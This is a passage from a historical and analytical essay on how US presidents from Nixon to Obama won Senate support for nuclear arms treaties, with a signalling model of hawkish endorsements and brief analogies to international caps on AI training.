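Jackson criticized the numbers in public once he had seen them. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger sent Haig a reply to use, calling it "absurd" to blame the agreement for the Soviet lead in payload, the weight missiles can carry, because that lead would have grown faster without an agreement. The reply was hard to rebut, since the United States had no land-based launchers under construction and the Soviet Union did.

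The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on August 3. The interim agreement was not a treaty, so Nixon asked both houses for a joint resolution, and the House passed it 329 to 7. Judging by the party percentages that Kreps and colleagues give, one Democrat and one Republican voted against the treaty, and both senators who opposed the interim agreement were Democrats.

### Jackson's amendment

Before the Senate voted on the interim agreement, Jackson proposed an amendment calling for any future treaty to give the two countries equal numbers of weapons. The White House backed the amendment because it changed nothing in the agreement Nixon had just signed. It passed 56 to 35 and became law with the resolution approving the agreement.

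Jackson nevertheless gained a good deal. His amendment put into law the equality that the Joint Chiefs had failed to get from Nixon, and it gave opponents of the next treaty an official standard to judge it by. He may also have gained influence over who negotiated that treaty. In an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a general recalled learning that Jackson had obtained the right to name the military's representative at the talks as part of what he received for his support. The account is secondhand, but it fits with the administration's purge of its arms control agency soon afterward, which Kreps and colleagues say was partly meant to placate hawks. Jackson also had expert help. Richard Perle had gone to work for him after the 1969 vote, according to a Cornell University Press biography of Paul Nitze. Perle had been one of the young assistants to Nitze, a veteran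 official who had organized a campaign for Safeguard.

Kreps and colleagues find it remarkable that Jackson accepted a promise to fix the problem later. A hawk would be unlikely to accept such a promise from a president he suspected of wanting disarmament for its own sake, so Jackson's acceptance is some of the best evidence that Nixon's record mattered to an informed senator.

### The opening to China

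The Moscow agreements were the second deal with a communist power that Nixon had asked conservatives to accept within a year. In July 1971 he announced he would visit Beijing. Later that month William F. Buckley Jr., the editor of *National Review* and brother of Senator James Buckley, joined eleven other conservatives in suspending their support for the administration. They objected to the approach to China and what they saw as America's weakening military position. That October the United Nations gave Taiwan's seat to Beijing, and in December John Ashbrook, a Republican congressman from Ohio, announced he would run against Nixon in the primaries. The communiqué that ended Nixon's visit in February 1972 made the withdrawal of American forces from Taiwan an ultimate objective. Buckley, who had traveled with the press, attacked it in print.

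Few voters followed them. Ashbrook won about 10 percent in the New Hampshire primary, 9 percent in Florida and 10 percent in California. In November John Schmitz, a conservative congressman running for a third party, got 1.4 percent of the national vote.

Congress never had to vote on the communiqué, so the rebels had no bill to defeat. Nixon also kept the American embassy and defense treaty with Taiwan, so conservatives had a worrying statement but few immediate losses. He could also offer them a hawkish reason for the visit, since China and the Soviet Union were enemies and friendship with one put pressure on the other. Most important, the two men who could have led a serious revolt did not, and conservatives who doubted Nixon could follow their example. Goldwater remained loyal, and Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, had gone to Taiwan as Nixon's envoy in October 1971 to reassure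 its government.

The White House remembered this when it prepared to sell the Moscow agreements. Kissinger predicted "a couple of days" of protest, like the protest after the China communiqué, and thought some screaming from the right would help with the Russians.

### Weighing the explanations

In private, the senators who mattered asked about almost nothing except the terms of the agreements. The theory of the hawk's advantage predicts that conservatives would have worried less about the terms because they trusted Nixon's record. Haig attributed their restraint to a lack of alternatives, telling Kissinger during the summit that the Republican right would cause real difficulties but had "nowhere else to go." The Democrats nominated George McGovern, who wanted deep cuts in military spending, over Jackson. If Jackson had won the nomination, Nixon would have had to spend the autumn defending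 an agreement that left the Soviets ahead in launchers, against an opponent with stronger hawkish credentials on arms control.

The mood against military spending has the best documentary support of any explanation. Nixon cited it in his orders to Haig, and in March he had told his advisers about land-based missiles, "We can't build and they know it." The treaty mostly gave up defenses that the Senate was unlikely to fund. Congress later refused to pay for the defensive site around Washington, and the one in North Dakota closed in 1975. The mood also explains the votes of doves, who would probably have supported such a treaty from any president. The Senate had already approved one arms agreement by a large majority under a Democrat, Lyndon Johnson, when it passed the Outer Space Treaty 88 to 0. But the mood cannot explain why hawks went along, and it gave Dominick and James Buckley a reason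 to object.

For hawks, the terms probably mattered more. They allowed the United States to keep its MIRVs and bombers and to build Trident, and they froze a kind of launcher it was not building. Nationalists had little to complain about because no foreign body would enforce the agreements and no inspector would enter the country. A cap on AI training, by contrast, would restrict the newest technology, in which the United States wants to lead, and it would need inspectors because satellites cannot show what a data center is computing.

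The mood at the time and the terms of the agreements probably account for most of the 88 Senate votes in favor. Nixon's reputation seems to have had more effect on what he had to give hawks than on whether the agreements passed, because he could satisfy them with weapons he already wanted and a promise about the next treaty. We can't be sure from this one case, because no dovish president took the same terms to the same Senate.

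### How long the support lasted

Hawks had accepted the agreements on conditions, and within a few years many had turned against détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. In 1973 Zumwalt discovered that Kissinger had signed an undisclosed clarification with the Soviet ambassador the previous July. Its wording could in theory have allowed the Soviets unlimited missiles on diesel submarines. Jackson made it public in 1974. The two governments closed the loophole, but the episode made Kissinger's assurances harder to believe. The Soviet Union also began testing MIRVs in 1973, which threatened the American advantage that had made the unequal numbers tolerable. The Joint Chiefs had warned of this in June 1972.

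After Nixon resigned in August 1974, several people who had helped him campaigned against his policy. Nitze, who had served on the negotiating team, argued that the United States could have got better terms. Zumwalt, who had supplied the words "in accord," became a public critic of Kissinger. In 1976 Reagan attacked détente and nearly won the Republican nomination over Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, who had stopped using the word.

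The ABM Treaty survived much longer, but by 2001 a Republican administration again wanted a national missile defense. Two months after the September 11 attacks, Burr (2001) wrote in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that George W. Bush's officials considered such a defense essential to "homeland security" and were determined to get rid of the treaty's strict limits. Bush gave the required six months' notice that December, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002 without a Senate vote.

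## How Reagan won support for the 1987 missile treaty

In December 1987, eleven years after campaigning against détente, Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles, and the Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. The treaty addressed two complaints that hawks had made about arms control since 1972, because it left both countries with the same number of these missiles, zero, and let American inspectors into the Soviet Union. Some of Reagan's longtime supporters still called it appeasement.

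### An offer few expected Moscow to accept

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe from well inside Soviet territory. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to base 572 American missiles in Europe and to negotiate in the meantime. Reagan inherited the plan along with large protests against it. He responded in a speech at the National Press Club on November 18, 1981, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* (2013), by offering to cancel the American missiles if the Soviets dismantled theirs. This "zero option" asked Moscow to scrap missiles it had already built in exchange for the United States not installing its own.

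Reagan's advisers had fought a few days earlier over whether to propose zero missiles. Alexander Haig, by then secretary of state, thought zero could not be a basis for negotiation and wanted to ask for "the lowest possible number" of missiles. When Reagan and his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, objected, Haig conceded that zero was the ultimate goal. "Then we should say so," Weinberger replied, and Reagan agreed. In *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, the historian Granieri also quotes Weinberger arguing that October for a bold plan "to capture world opinion."

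Many arms control specialists saw the offer, with some reason, as a clever way to avoid an agreement. Its main designer at the Pentagon was Richard Perle, Senator Jackson's former aide. According to Wittner, Perle told the press he did not believe the two countries could settle their differences by treaty and then rely on compliance. Moscow rejected the offer, and Reagan (1981) wrote in his diary that the Soviet news agency was "screaming bloody murder."

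The administration told Reagan's supporters that strength came first. When a television interviewer asked Weinberger, half joking, whether the administration had always been "secret doves," he answered that the policy had always been to rearm so that the United States could negotiate effectively. The offer of zero missiles also fit Reagan's old criticism of SALT II, the 1979 treaty meant to follow the 1972 agreements. He had objected that it only slowed the growth of arsenals and that the Soviets cheated. Going to zero would reduce arsenals, and it would be easier to police than a ceiling because any missile an inspector found would be a violation.

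### Deploying first, then walking out

American allies wanted something more flexible, and in March 1983 Reagan proposed an interim limit above zero. In an interview that month, published by the Reagan Library, he said he had always promised to negotiate in good faith on "any legitimate proposal." The later story that he held out for zero for six years is therefore slightly oversimplified, though he did hold out for equality. Every interim offer gave both countries the same number, the standard Jackson had written into law in 1972.

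The first American missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, and the Soviets left the talks. Reagan had expected to face pressure to bring them back with a new offer. In October he had written in his diary, "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet."

Talks resumed once Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the two leaders met at Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. They agreed in principle to remove these missiles from Europe, then discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev made the larger deal conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research program for a shield against missiles. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal.

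Many conservatives were more alarmed by how close Reagan came to a deal at Reykjavik than by his failure to reach one. *Human Events*, a conservative weekly, ran the headline "Conservatives Very Relieved by Close Call At Reykjavik," which Samuel cites in an essay on conservative intellectuals and the summits. Henry Kissinger was also worried, and argued in *The Reykjavik Revolution* (1986) that halving long-range forces would still leave them vulnerable. But Reagan could point to his walkout when television anchors asked a year later how he could reassure Americans who feared he would concede too much. He said he would never sign a treaty just to have one, and added, "That's why I walked out of Reykjavik."

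By the end of 1986 Reagan needed a success. His administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua, and he noted in his diary that 60 percent of Americans did not think he was telling the truth about it. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, without waiting for a deal on SDI. During the year the two sides added shorter-range missiles to the proposed ban and extended it to cover their missiles worldwide.

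### Inspectors in Utah and the Urals

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty at the White House on December 8, 1987. At the signing, Reagan recited the Russian proverb "trust, but verify." UPI (1987) reported that Reagan answered "I like it" when Gorbachev complained that he repeated the proverb at every meeting.

The proverb stood for inspection terms, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*, that no earlier nuclear treaty between the two countries had contained. Inspectors would watch the removal of the banned missiles, including those in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In the first years, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites. American inspectors would live beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors would live beside a plant in Utah that had made parts for the American missiles.

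The missile plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20, and it still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that looked very similar. Satellite photographs might not have shown the difference, so the Soviets could have passed off new SS-20s as SS-25s. The negotiators made this much harder by stationing inspectors at the plant's gate. The Soviets also agreed to open SS-25 shelters on request so that American satellites could photograph what was inside.

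Hawks objected most often that the Soviets would cheat, and Reagan shared that concern. In the week before the signing, his administration was accusing Moscow of violating the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The new treaty's verification terms let him agree that the Soviets cheated and still ask for a vote. Some hawks accepted this. The Spectator (1987) reported that the terms were drawing Orrin Hatch, a conservative senator from Utah, toward approval. The Heritage Foundation had published a paper against the deal in May, but after the summit its *Whither the Spirit of Washington?* credited Reagan's tenacity for the result and noted that Moscow had until recently rejected such strict verification procedures.

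Others thought the inspections were for show. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, called them a "Potemkin village drill," meaning that the Soviets would show inspectors only what they wanted them to see. Joseph Douglass argued in the libertarian magazine Reason (1988) that verification was of little use if nobody knew how many missiles to look for or where. This was the best of the technical objections, because the starting count came from the Soviets' own declarations. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, proposed a Senate amendment to delay the treaty until the president certified those figures. It lost 81 to 13, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (1988).

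By 1987 the United States was the side limiting inspections. Most of the proposals for more intrusive inspections came from the Soviets, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). American negotiators also insisted that each side keep its warheads and destroy only the missiles, partly to protect secret technology from Soviet inspectors, as Time reported. Governments that want to inspect a rival's data centers would face the same discomfort when the rival asked to inspect theirs.

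### The revolt on the right

Among the treaty's conservative critics, activists said that no agreement with Moscow could be safe, while strategists, including some who had negotiated with Moscow, said that this one would weaken the defense of Europe.

Howard Phillips, who ran a lobbying group called the Conservative Caucus, led the activists. Just before the summit, Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted him as saying that conservatives had wanted to give the president the benefit of the doubt. Four days before the signing, he called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda" and a weak man with a strong wife. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty* reported that he and Richard Viguerie, a fund-raiser, had launched an Anti-Appeasement Alliance with about 25 charter members. In January 1988, an advertisement in the *Washington Times*, reproduced in Unredacted (2010), compared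 Reagan with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who gave way to Hitler at Munich.

Viguerie and Phillips had less to lose than the label "Reagan's supporters" suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* reported that Viguerie had backed two other candidates for the 1980 nomination and that Phillips had long been one of the president's harshest critics. Both also led organizations that depended on donations from angry conservatives.

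Richard Nixon and Kissinger, who had won the right's support for the 1972 agreements, were harder to dismiss. They wrote a joint article against the 1987 treaty, and *National Review* ran an essay by them in its May 22, 1987, issue under the cover line "Reagan's Suicide Pact." They feared that once the American missiles had gone, Western Europe would face much larger Soviet conventional forces with a weaker nuclear guarantee. Kissinger also lobbied Reagan in person and doubted that inspections would work. In October even William Clark (1987), a former national security adviser loyal to Reagan, sent the president one of Kissinger's articles with a note calling it "compelling."

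Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman running for president, argued that the deal's attractive numbers weren't reason enough to accept it. The Heritage Foundation's May paper, *INF Arms Control*, sets out his case. Under the proposal then being discussed, the Soviets would have given up more than six warheads for every American one. Kemp granted that this made the deal look too good to refuse, but he thought Moscow would gladly accept those terms to separate Europe from American protection. On this view, the lopsided exchange was evidence of a trap, so a better Soviet offer would only have made him more suspicious.

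In the Senate, Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming and Helms led the resistance. Helms argued that the treaty was a sham because the warheads survived. *Time* thought this argument made him sound like a liberal. He also claimed that Gorbachev had no authority to sign because he was an official of the Communist Party, not the government.

### How the White House answered

The campaign for the treaty started with its most likely opponents. On November 23, Reagan told a group of his own activists that the treaty was "a good bargain," in which the Soviets gave up four warheads for each American one (Reagan Library, *11/23/1987 Briefing for Reagan Activists on INF*, 1987). He said he supported it "not because I have any illusions about the Soviet system." He recalled that critics had once dismissed his offer as too one-sided, and said patience had proved them wrong. He promised never to trade away SDI,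 which he described as an insurance policy against Soviet cheating, and asked for help in winning money for the Nicaraguan rebels. A week later he told the Heritage Foundation that he would walk away from a bad deal, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Would ‘Walk Away From’ Bad Soviet Deal, Reagan Says*.

These promises were easy for him to make, since he already held the positions. Unlike Nixon in 1972, he did not announce new weapons alongside the treaty, and military spending had been falling since 1985.

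He also answered concerns about Europe by saying that thousands of short-range nuclear weapons would stay there, and that he would not negotiate over them unless the Soviets also gave up their advantage in tanks and artillery. George Shultz, the secretary of state, argued in Time's *A Reply to Nixon and Kissinger* that "we should collect our winnings." Weinberger's support mattered more, because he distrusted Gorbachev and said so. He had retired in November, and when reporters suggested that he had left over the treaty, he found the suggestion ironic, since he "had proposed the treaty in the first place."

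The campaign went wrong on December 3, when Reagan told four network anchors that his conservative critics were "ignorant" of the advances in verification (*Interview With Television Network Broadcasters*, 1987). He also said that deep down some of them had accepted that war was inevitable. Wallop called the remark offensive on the Senate floor. Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader and a presidential candidate, took Reagan to task at the White House the next day.

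In a memo preserved in the Reagan Library's *12/10/1987 Address to the Nation-Summit with Gorbachev* (1987), Frank Donatelli, the president's political director, warned that the "strongest supporters" were "questioning our resolve" and asked for passages showing that Reagan had not changed his view of the Soviet system. Reagan had spent decades earning his reputation as a hawk, but his staff found that a few warm remarks about Gorbachev could weaken it within a week.

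### Polls and the Senate

Republican voters liked the treaty far more than Republican candidates did. Time reported a CBS/New York Times poll in which 62 percent of adults and 63 percent of Republicans favored it. An NBC/Wall Street Journal poll of Republicans likely to vote in the first two contests for the 1988 nomination found 77 percent in favor in Iowa and 74 percent in New Hampshire. Of the party's six candidates, only Vice President George Bush supported the treaty wholeheartedly. Kemp, Haig, the televangelist Pat Robertson and Pete du Pont, a former governor, opposed it, and Dole hedged. In Time's view, the trailing candidates needed the hard-core conservatives to stay in the race. By mid-December Dole had decided to support the treaty, and a Los Angeles Times commentary put the four opponents' combined support at about 20 percent of Republican voters.

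One poll result doesn't fit the theory of the hawk's advantage well. In another question from CBS and the *New York Times*, 45 percent feared that Reagan would concede too much to Moscow, while 35 percent trusted him to stand firm, according to Reason (1988). Many Americans evidently approved of the treaty without trusting him to be tough. The question was about his future dealings with Gorbachev, so people may have trusted him on this deal and worried about the next one. But the terms may also have persuaded them, and "four of theirs for one of ours" might have sounded good from anyone.

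The House, which has no vote on treaties, endorsed this one 393 to 7 in April 1988. The Senate took five months and found flaws that the administration had missed, so Shultz returned to Geneva to fix them with his Soviet counterpart. Helms and his allies tried ten times to change the text. They never won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*, and Helms admitted, "I am licked."

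Reagan made his one real concession to Democrats, who controlled the Senate. His administration had tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defenses so that it could test parts of SDI. In response, Democrats insisted on a provision barring presidents from changing the Senate's understanding of a treaty without the Senate's approval, and 20 Republicans joined them. Reagan doubted that the provision was constitutional but accepted it. The Senate approved the missile treaty on May 27, in time for his summit in Moscow that weekend. Helms, Wallop, Gordon Humphrey, Steve Symms and one Democrat, Ernest Hollings, voted no.

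### What made the difference

Reagan's reputation mattered most because it left opponents of the INF treaty without a leader of his standing. He had helped lead the campaign against SALT II himself. Kenneth Adelman, his arms control director, remembered how conservatives had mocked Jimmy Carter for wanting to eliminate nuclear weapons: "We all made fun of it." Then their own hero proposed something more extreme, and they could not stop him. But Reagan's reputation did not win over Phillips, Kissinger or Kemp, and most Senate Democrats did not need a hawk's reassurance to support the treaty. Democrats held 54 seats, so the treaty needed about a dozen Republican votes, and Reagan got more than three times that.

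The evidence supports a narrower version of Reagan's preferred explanation, which was his military build-up. Without American missiles in Europe, the United States would have had nothing to trade, and Moscow had called the zero option a propaganda trick until the missiles arrived. The larger increase in spending is harder to connect to the treaty, since the military budget was already shrinking when Gorbachev made his main concessions.

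Wittner credits critics of the arms race, above all the peace movements in Europe and the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. He notes that 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had fought Carter's arms control, joined the administration in its first year. These officials had little interest in a treaty, and protest helps explain why they offered one. A 1983 Defense Department paper warned that if Washington abandoned the zero option, European opponents of the missiles would lose interest in the talks. But the protesters did not stop the deployments, and their marches had peaked years before the Senate voted.

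Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons explains why he went through with the treaty when the Soviets agreed to his offer. Weinberger said in private that no one he had ever dealt with detested nuclear weapons as much as Reagan did. A president who had made the offer only for propaganda might have found a reason to refuse in 1987, as several of his former advisers wanted him to. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* that Reagan saw the build-up, the missile shield and the treaty as consistent.

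Gorbachev's concessions did the most to help Reagan win support for the treaty. He separated the treaty from SDI, gave up far more missiles than the United States did, and accepted inspectors whom earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Except for the promise about SDI, every argument Reagan used with his own side rested on something Gorbachev had conceded. Even the most credible hawk would have struggled to win support for a treaty on the terms the Soviets offered in 1983.

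### What another leader could copy

A president without Reagan's past could still choose a limit that is equal and easy to explain, and let hawks help write it. Weinberger could hardly oppose the limit in 1987 after championing it in 1981. Such a president could also refuse to sign without inspections, or walk out of a summit rather than give up something hawks value. Voters can see a walkout for themselves, whatever they thought of the president before.

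A president would find it harder to win such favorable terms on AI. Equal limits required the Soviets to give up more in 1987 because they had more missiles. The United States leads in AI, so an equal cap on training could constrain it more than China, and a president could not boast of a four-to-one bargain. Waiting would also be harder, because AI companies release more capable systems every few months, while Reagan waited six years for the answer he wanted from Moscow. Some scholars also think a hawkish leader does best with a dovish counterpart abroad, as Reagan had in Gorbachev, and a president cannot choose the other country's leader.

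### The end of the treaty

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections continued for another ten years, then ended as the treaty provided. Years later, the American government accused Russia of building a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied breaking the treaty.

Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it formally did so on August 2, 2019. His administration mainly cited Russia's violation, but it also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and had built up its own missiles in the Pacific. The second reason would have applied even if Russia had complied, because the treaty barred the United States from building weapons that China was free to deploy.

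## What presidents without hawkish credentials paid for ratification

Nixon and Reagan gave hawks little that they had not wanted to give anyway. Jimmy Carter, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, who were not known as hawks, also asked the Senate to approve arms treaties. Carter promised a larger military budget and never got a vote, Clinton lost his vote, and Obama won after promising to renew the American nuclear arsenal. Kreps and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a dove can get a treaty approved but has to make larger side payments, which are concessions on other matters, usually in the form of weapons the treaty does not limit. They call the extra concessions the ratification premium. They think Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China but would have had to concede more.

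### Why senators doubt a dove's signature

Their model has three American players. The president negotiates the treaty and knows whether the rival will keep it. The pivotal senator casts the vote that decides whether the treaty reaches two-thirds, without knowing whether the rival will comply. The endorser is a senator who specializes in defense, knows as much as the president, and is usually more hawkish than other senators.

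All three want military strength relative to the rival, and all three want to keep resources for other uses. The model combines these wishes in one formula:

payoff = (1 − own effort) + g × own effort ÷ (own effort + rival's effort)

"Effort" is the share of its resources that a country spends on its military. The first part of the formula is what is left for everything else. The fraction is the country's share of the two sides' combined effort, which determines how much it gets of what they are competing for. The number g measures how much a player cares about that competition, so hawks have a higher g than doves.

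As an invented example, suppose the United States spends 0.15 and its rival 0.10, and a treaty would cut these to 0.12 and 0.08. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 0.10.

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

If the rival complies, the American share of total effort stays at 60 percent, and the hawk and the dove both gain the 0.03 saved. If the rival cheats, the American share falls to about 55 percent, and the hawk loses more from that drop than it gains from the savings. The dove still gains slightly, because it would have liked to cut spending to 0.10 even without a treaty. The same is true of any president whose g is below 0.55.

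A hawk would therefore sign only if the rival was going to comply, while a dove would sign either way. Senators can therefore take a hawk's signature, but not a dove's, as evidence that the treaty is safe.

Without side payments, a dovish president can either propose cuts modest enough for the hawkish endorser to approve or propose deeper cuts and risk defeat. Senators have to reject some of these deeper treaties, even though many are safe, because a dove who could count on approval would also send them unsafe ones.

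### Why a bought endorsement still counts

In the model, senators can trust a colleague whose support the president won with concessions, because the size of those concessions is informative. An informed hawk demands more to endorse a treaty the rival will break.

Suppose the endorser is the hawk in the table and belongs to the other party, which values denying the president a victory at 0.05. If the rival will comply, the treaty gives the endorser 0.03 more than no treaty, so a side payment worth 0.02 is enough to win the endorsement. If the rival will cheat, the treaty leaves the endorser about 0.02 worse off, and the side payment must be worth about 0.07. Senators who see an endorsement won for 0.02 can conclude that the treaty is safe. The dove gains 0.03 from a safe treaty, which is more than the side payment it requires, but less than 0.01 from an unsafe one, which is not.

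This also explains why presidents bargain with specialists rather than with the pivotal senator. To convince an uninformed senator that a treaty is safe, a president would have to offer more than any president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to offer. A specialist already knows whether the treaty is safe. But the argument works only if the specialist is informed and the other senators can see what the specialist received for endorsing the treaty, because they judge the treaty by it.

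### Carter and SALT II

Carter promised in his inaugural address to move toward eliminating all nuclear weapons. He then cut planned defense spending and canceled the B-1 bomber, which hawks had counted on when they accepted SALT I. In June 1979 he signed SALT II with Leonid Brezhnev. His party controlled the Senate, but Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, had calculated in November 1978 that he needed the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

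Carter had trouble finding an endorser for SALT II. To please Henry Jackson, the administration had let one of Jackson's protégés, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter win approval for the treaty that returned the Panama Canal to Panama, but he was planning to run for president and came out against SALT II in June.

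That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with conservative credentials and a reputation for knowing military affairs. Another Democrat, Lawton Chiles, said of the treaty, "It hurts your head," and that busy senators looked for somebody they could trust. In July Nunn offered his support in return for substantial increases in the defense budget. He and two colleagues soon asked for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had promised America's allies 3 percent. Three other senators had already urged Carter not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building up weapons it did not cover.

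In a September memorandum, *The Defense Budget*, Defense Secretary Brown and Budget Director McIntyre advised Carter to stay at 3 percent. They thought Nunn was flexible on the numbers, but warned that the recent discovery of a Soviet combat unit in Cuba had emboldened the treaty's critics. The unit had probably been there since the 1962 missile crisis, but the news delayed the hearings and made American intelligence look unreliable just when senators were asking whether it could catch Soviet cheating. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in November, by 9 votes to 6.

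On December 12, Carter (1979) promised in *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council* that defense funding would grow by more than 5 percent after inflation in 1981 and by an average of more than 4.5 percent a year over five years. This was close to what Nunn had asked for, but the figures referred to the money Carter would ask Congress to authorize. He promised only that actual spending would rise by more than 3 percent in 1981. Nunn was not fully satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's slipping military position.

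The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. On January 3 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II, according to the American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980). He did not formally withdraw the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it.

Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close, citing the political scientist Dan Caldwell's conclusion that the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. That is hard to check, since Nunn was still uncommitted then and Carter did not come close to meeting his demands until December. The invasion fits the model better. It changed what senators believed about Soviet intentions, and more defense spending could not reassure people who now expected Moscow to cheat.

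### Clinton and the test ban

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, in September 1996. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up for two years and demanded that Clinton first submit two unrelated agreements. In the fall of 1999 Democrats prepared a resolution to request a vote by the following March. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had polled his members and was fairly sure the treaty would lose, so he offered a vote within days. The Democrats negotiated slightly more time and accepted.

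In *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, Kimball (1999), who supported the treaty, blames Clinton as well as Lott for its defeat. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had been lobbying Republicans for weeks before the White House began a serious campaign. The administration needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators. Senior military leaders, including four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty, and a poll in June had found 80 percent of Republicans in favor of it.

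Clinton had no Republican ally whom undecided senators would follow on the test ban treaty. Richard Lugar and John Warner might have played that part, but both announced that they would vote no. Clinton had also made his main concession in 1995, when he promised the weapons laboratories a large program to keep warheads reliable without tests. Four years later, opponents could take the program for granted and still vote against the treaty.

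Many senators did not want to approve the treaty or be seen killing it, and 62 of them signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. Postponing it required unanimous consent, and a few hard-liners, including Helms and Kyl, refused. The treaty failed on October 13 by 48 votes to 51, with one senator answering "present" (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). Only four Republicans voted for it. *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999) noted that it was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age.

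### Bush's treaty and Obama's

George W. Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, on May 24, 2002. It committed the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by 2012. It had no inspection rules of its own and relied on those of a 1991 treaty. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it flimsy, and his attempt to add stronger verification failed 50 to 45. Several Democrats criticized the terms at length, according to Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*, but doves preferred a modest treaty to none. The Senate approved the treaty 95 to 0 on March 6, 2003 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress*, 2003).

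Obama signed New START with Russia on April 8, 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and restored inspections, which had lapsed the previous December. By some counts it cut less than Bush's treaty had, because it counted each bomber as a single warhead, so Obama's staff expected an easy vote. But Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions, a Republican from Alabama, argued that someone with that philosophy could not negotiate effectively. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have said "trust us" to legislators but Obama could not.

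Obama needed the votes of at least nine Republicans, who looked to Kyl for guidance. Administration officials contacted him at least 30 times. He wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear warheads, and when Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May, he included a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the plan also included well over $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Republicans gained six Senate seats in November. The White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010) raised the figure for the laboratories and factories to more than $85 billion, with $4.1 billion of the increase due in the first five years.

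Kyl announced on November 16 that he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* quotes a Senate staff member as saying "the price for New START just went up." Obama went ahead without him, kept the money on offer, and wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not restrict American missile defenses. He also collected endorsements from senior officers and from five former secretaries of state who had served Republican presidents. On December 21 Bob Corker, a conservative Republican from Tennessee, announced his support, citing the treaty and "all the things we have done" because of it.

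The next day the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. The Senate attached conditions, which are printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Before the treaty took effect, Obama had to certify that he intended to modernize or replace American nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines. He also had to certify that he would seek full funding for two new nuclear facilities and that developing missile defenses remained American policy.

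Kyl voted no, although he had won the extra money in negotiations and the Senate had accepted two of his amendments on modernization. John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, also voted no after the Senate accepted an amendment of his on missile defense. The extra money from Obama may have persuaded Corker.

Neither side was happy with the bargain for long. Within a few years, modernization spending fell short of the plan. Arms control analyst Kingston Reif noted that Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee responded by trying to block money for carrying out the treaty. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear buildup. The United States is still building the new bombers, missiles and submarines.

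| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | What hawks received |
|---|---|---|---|
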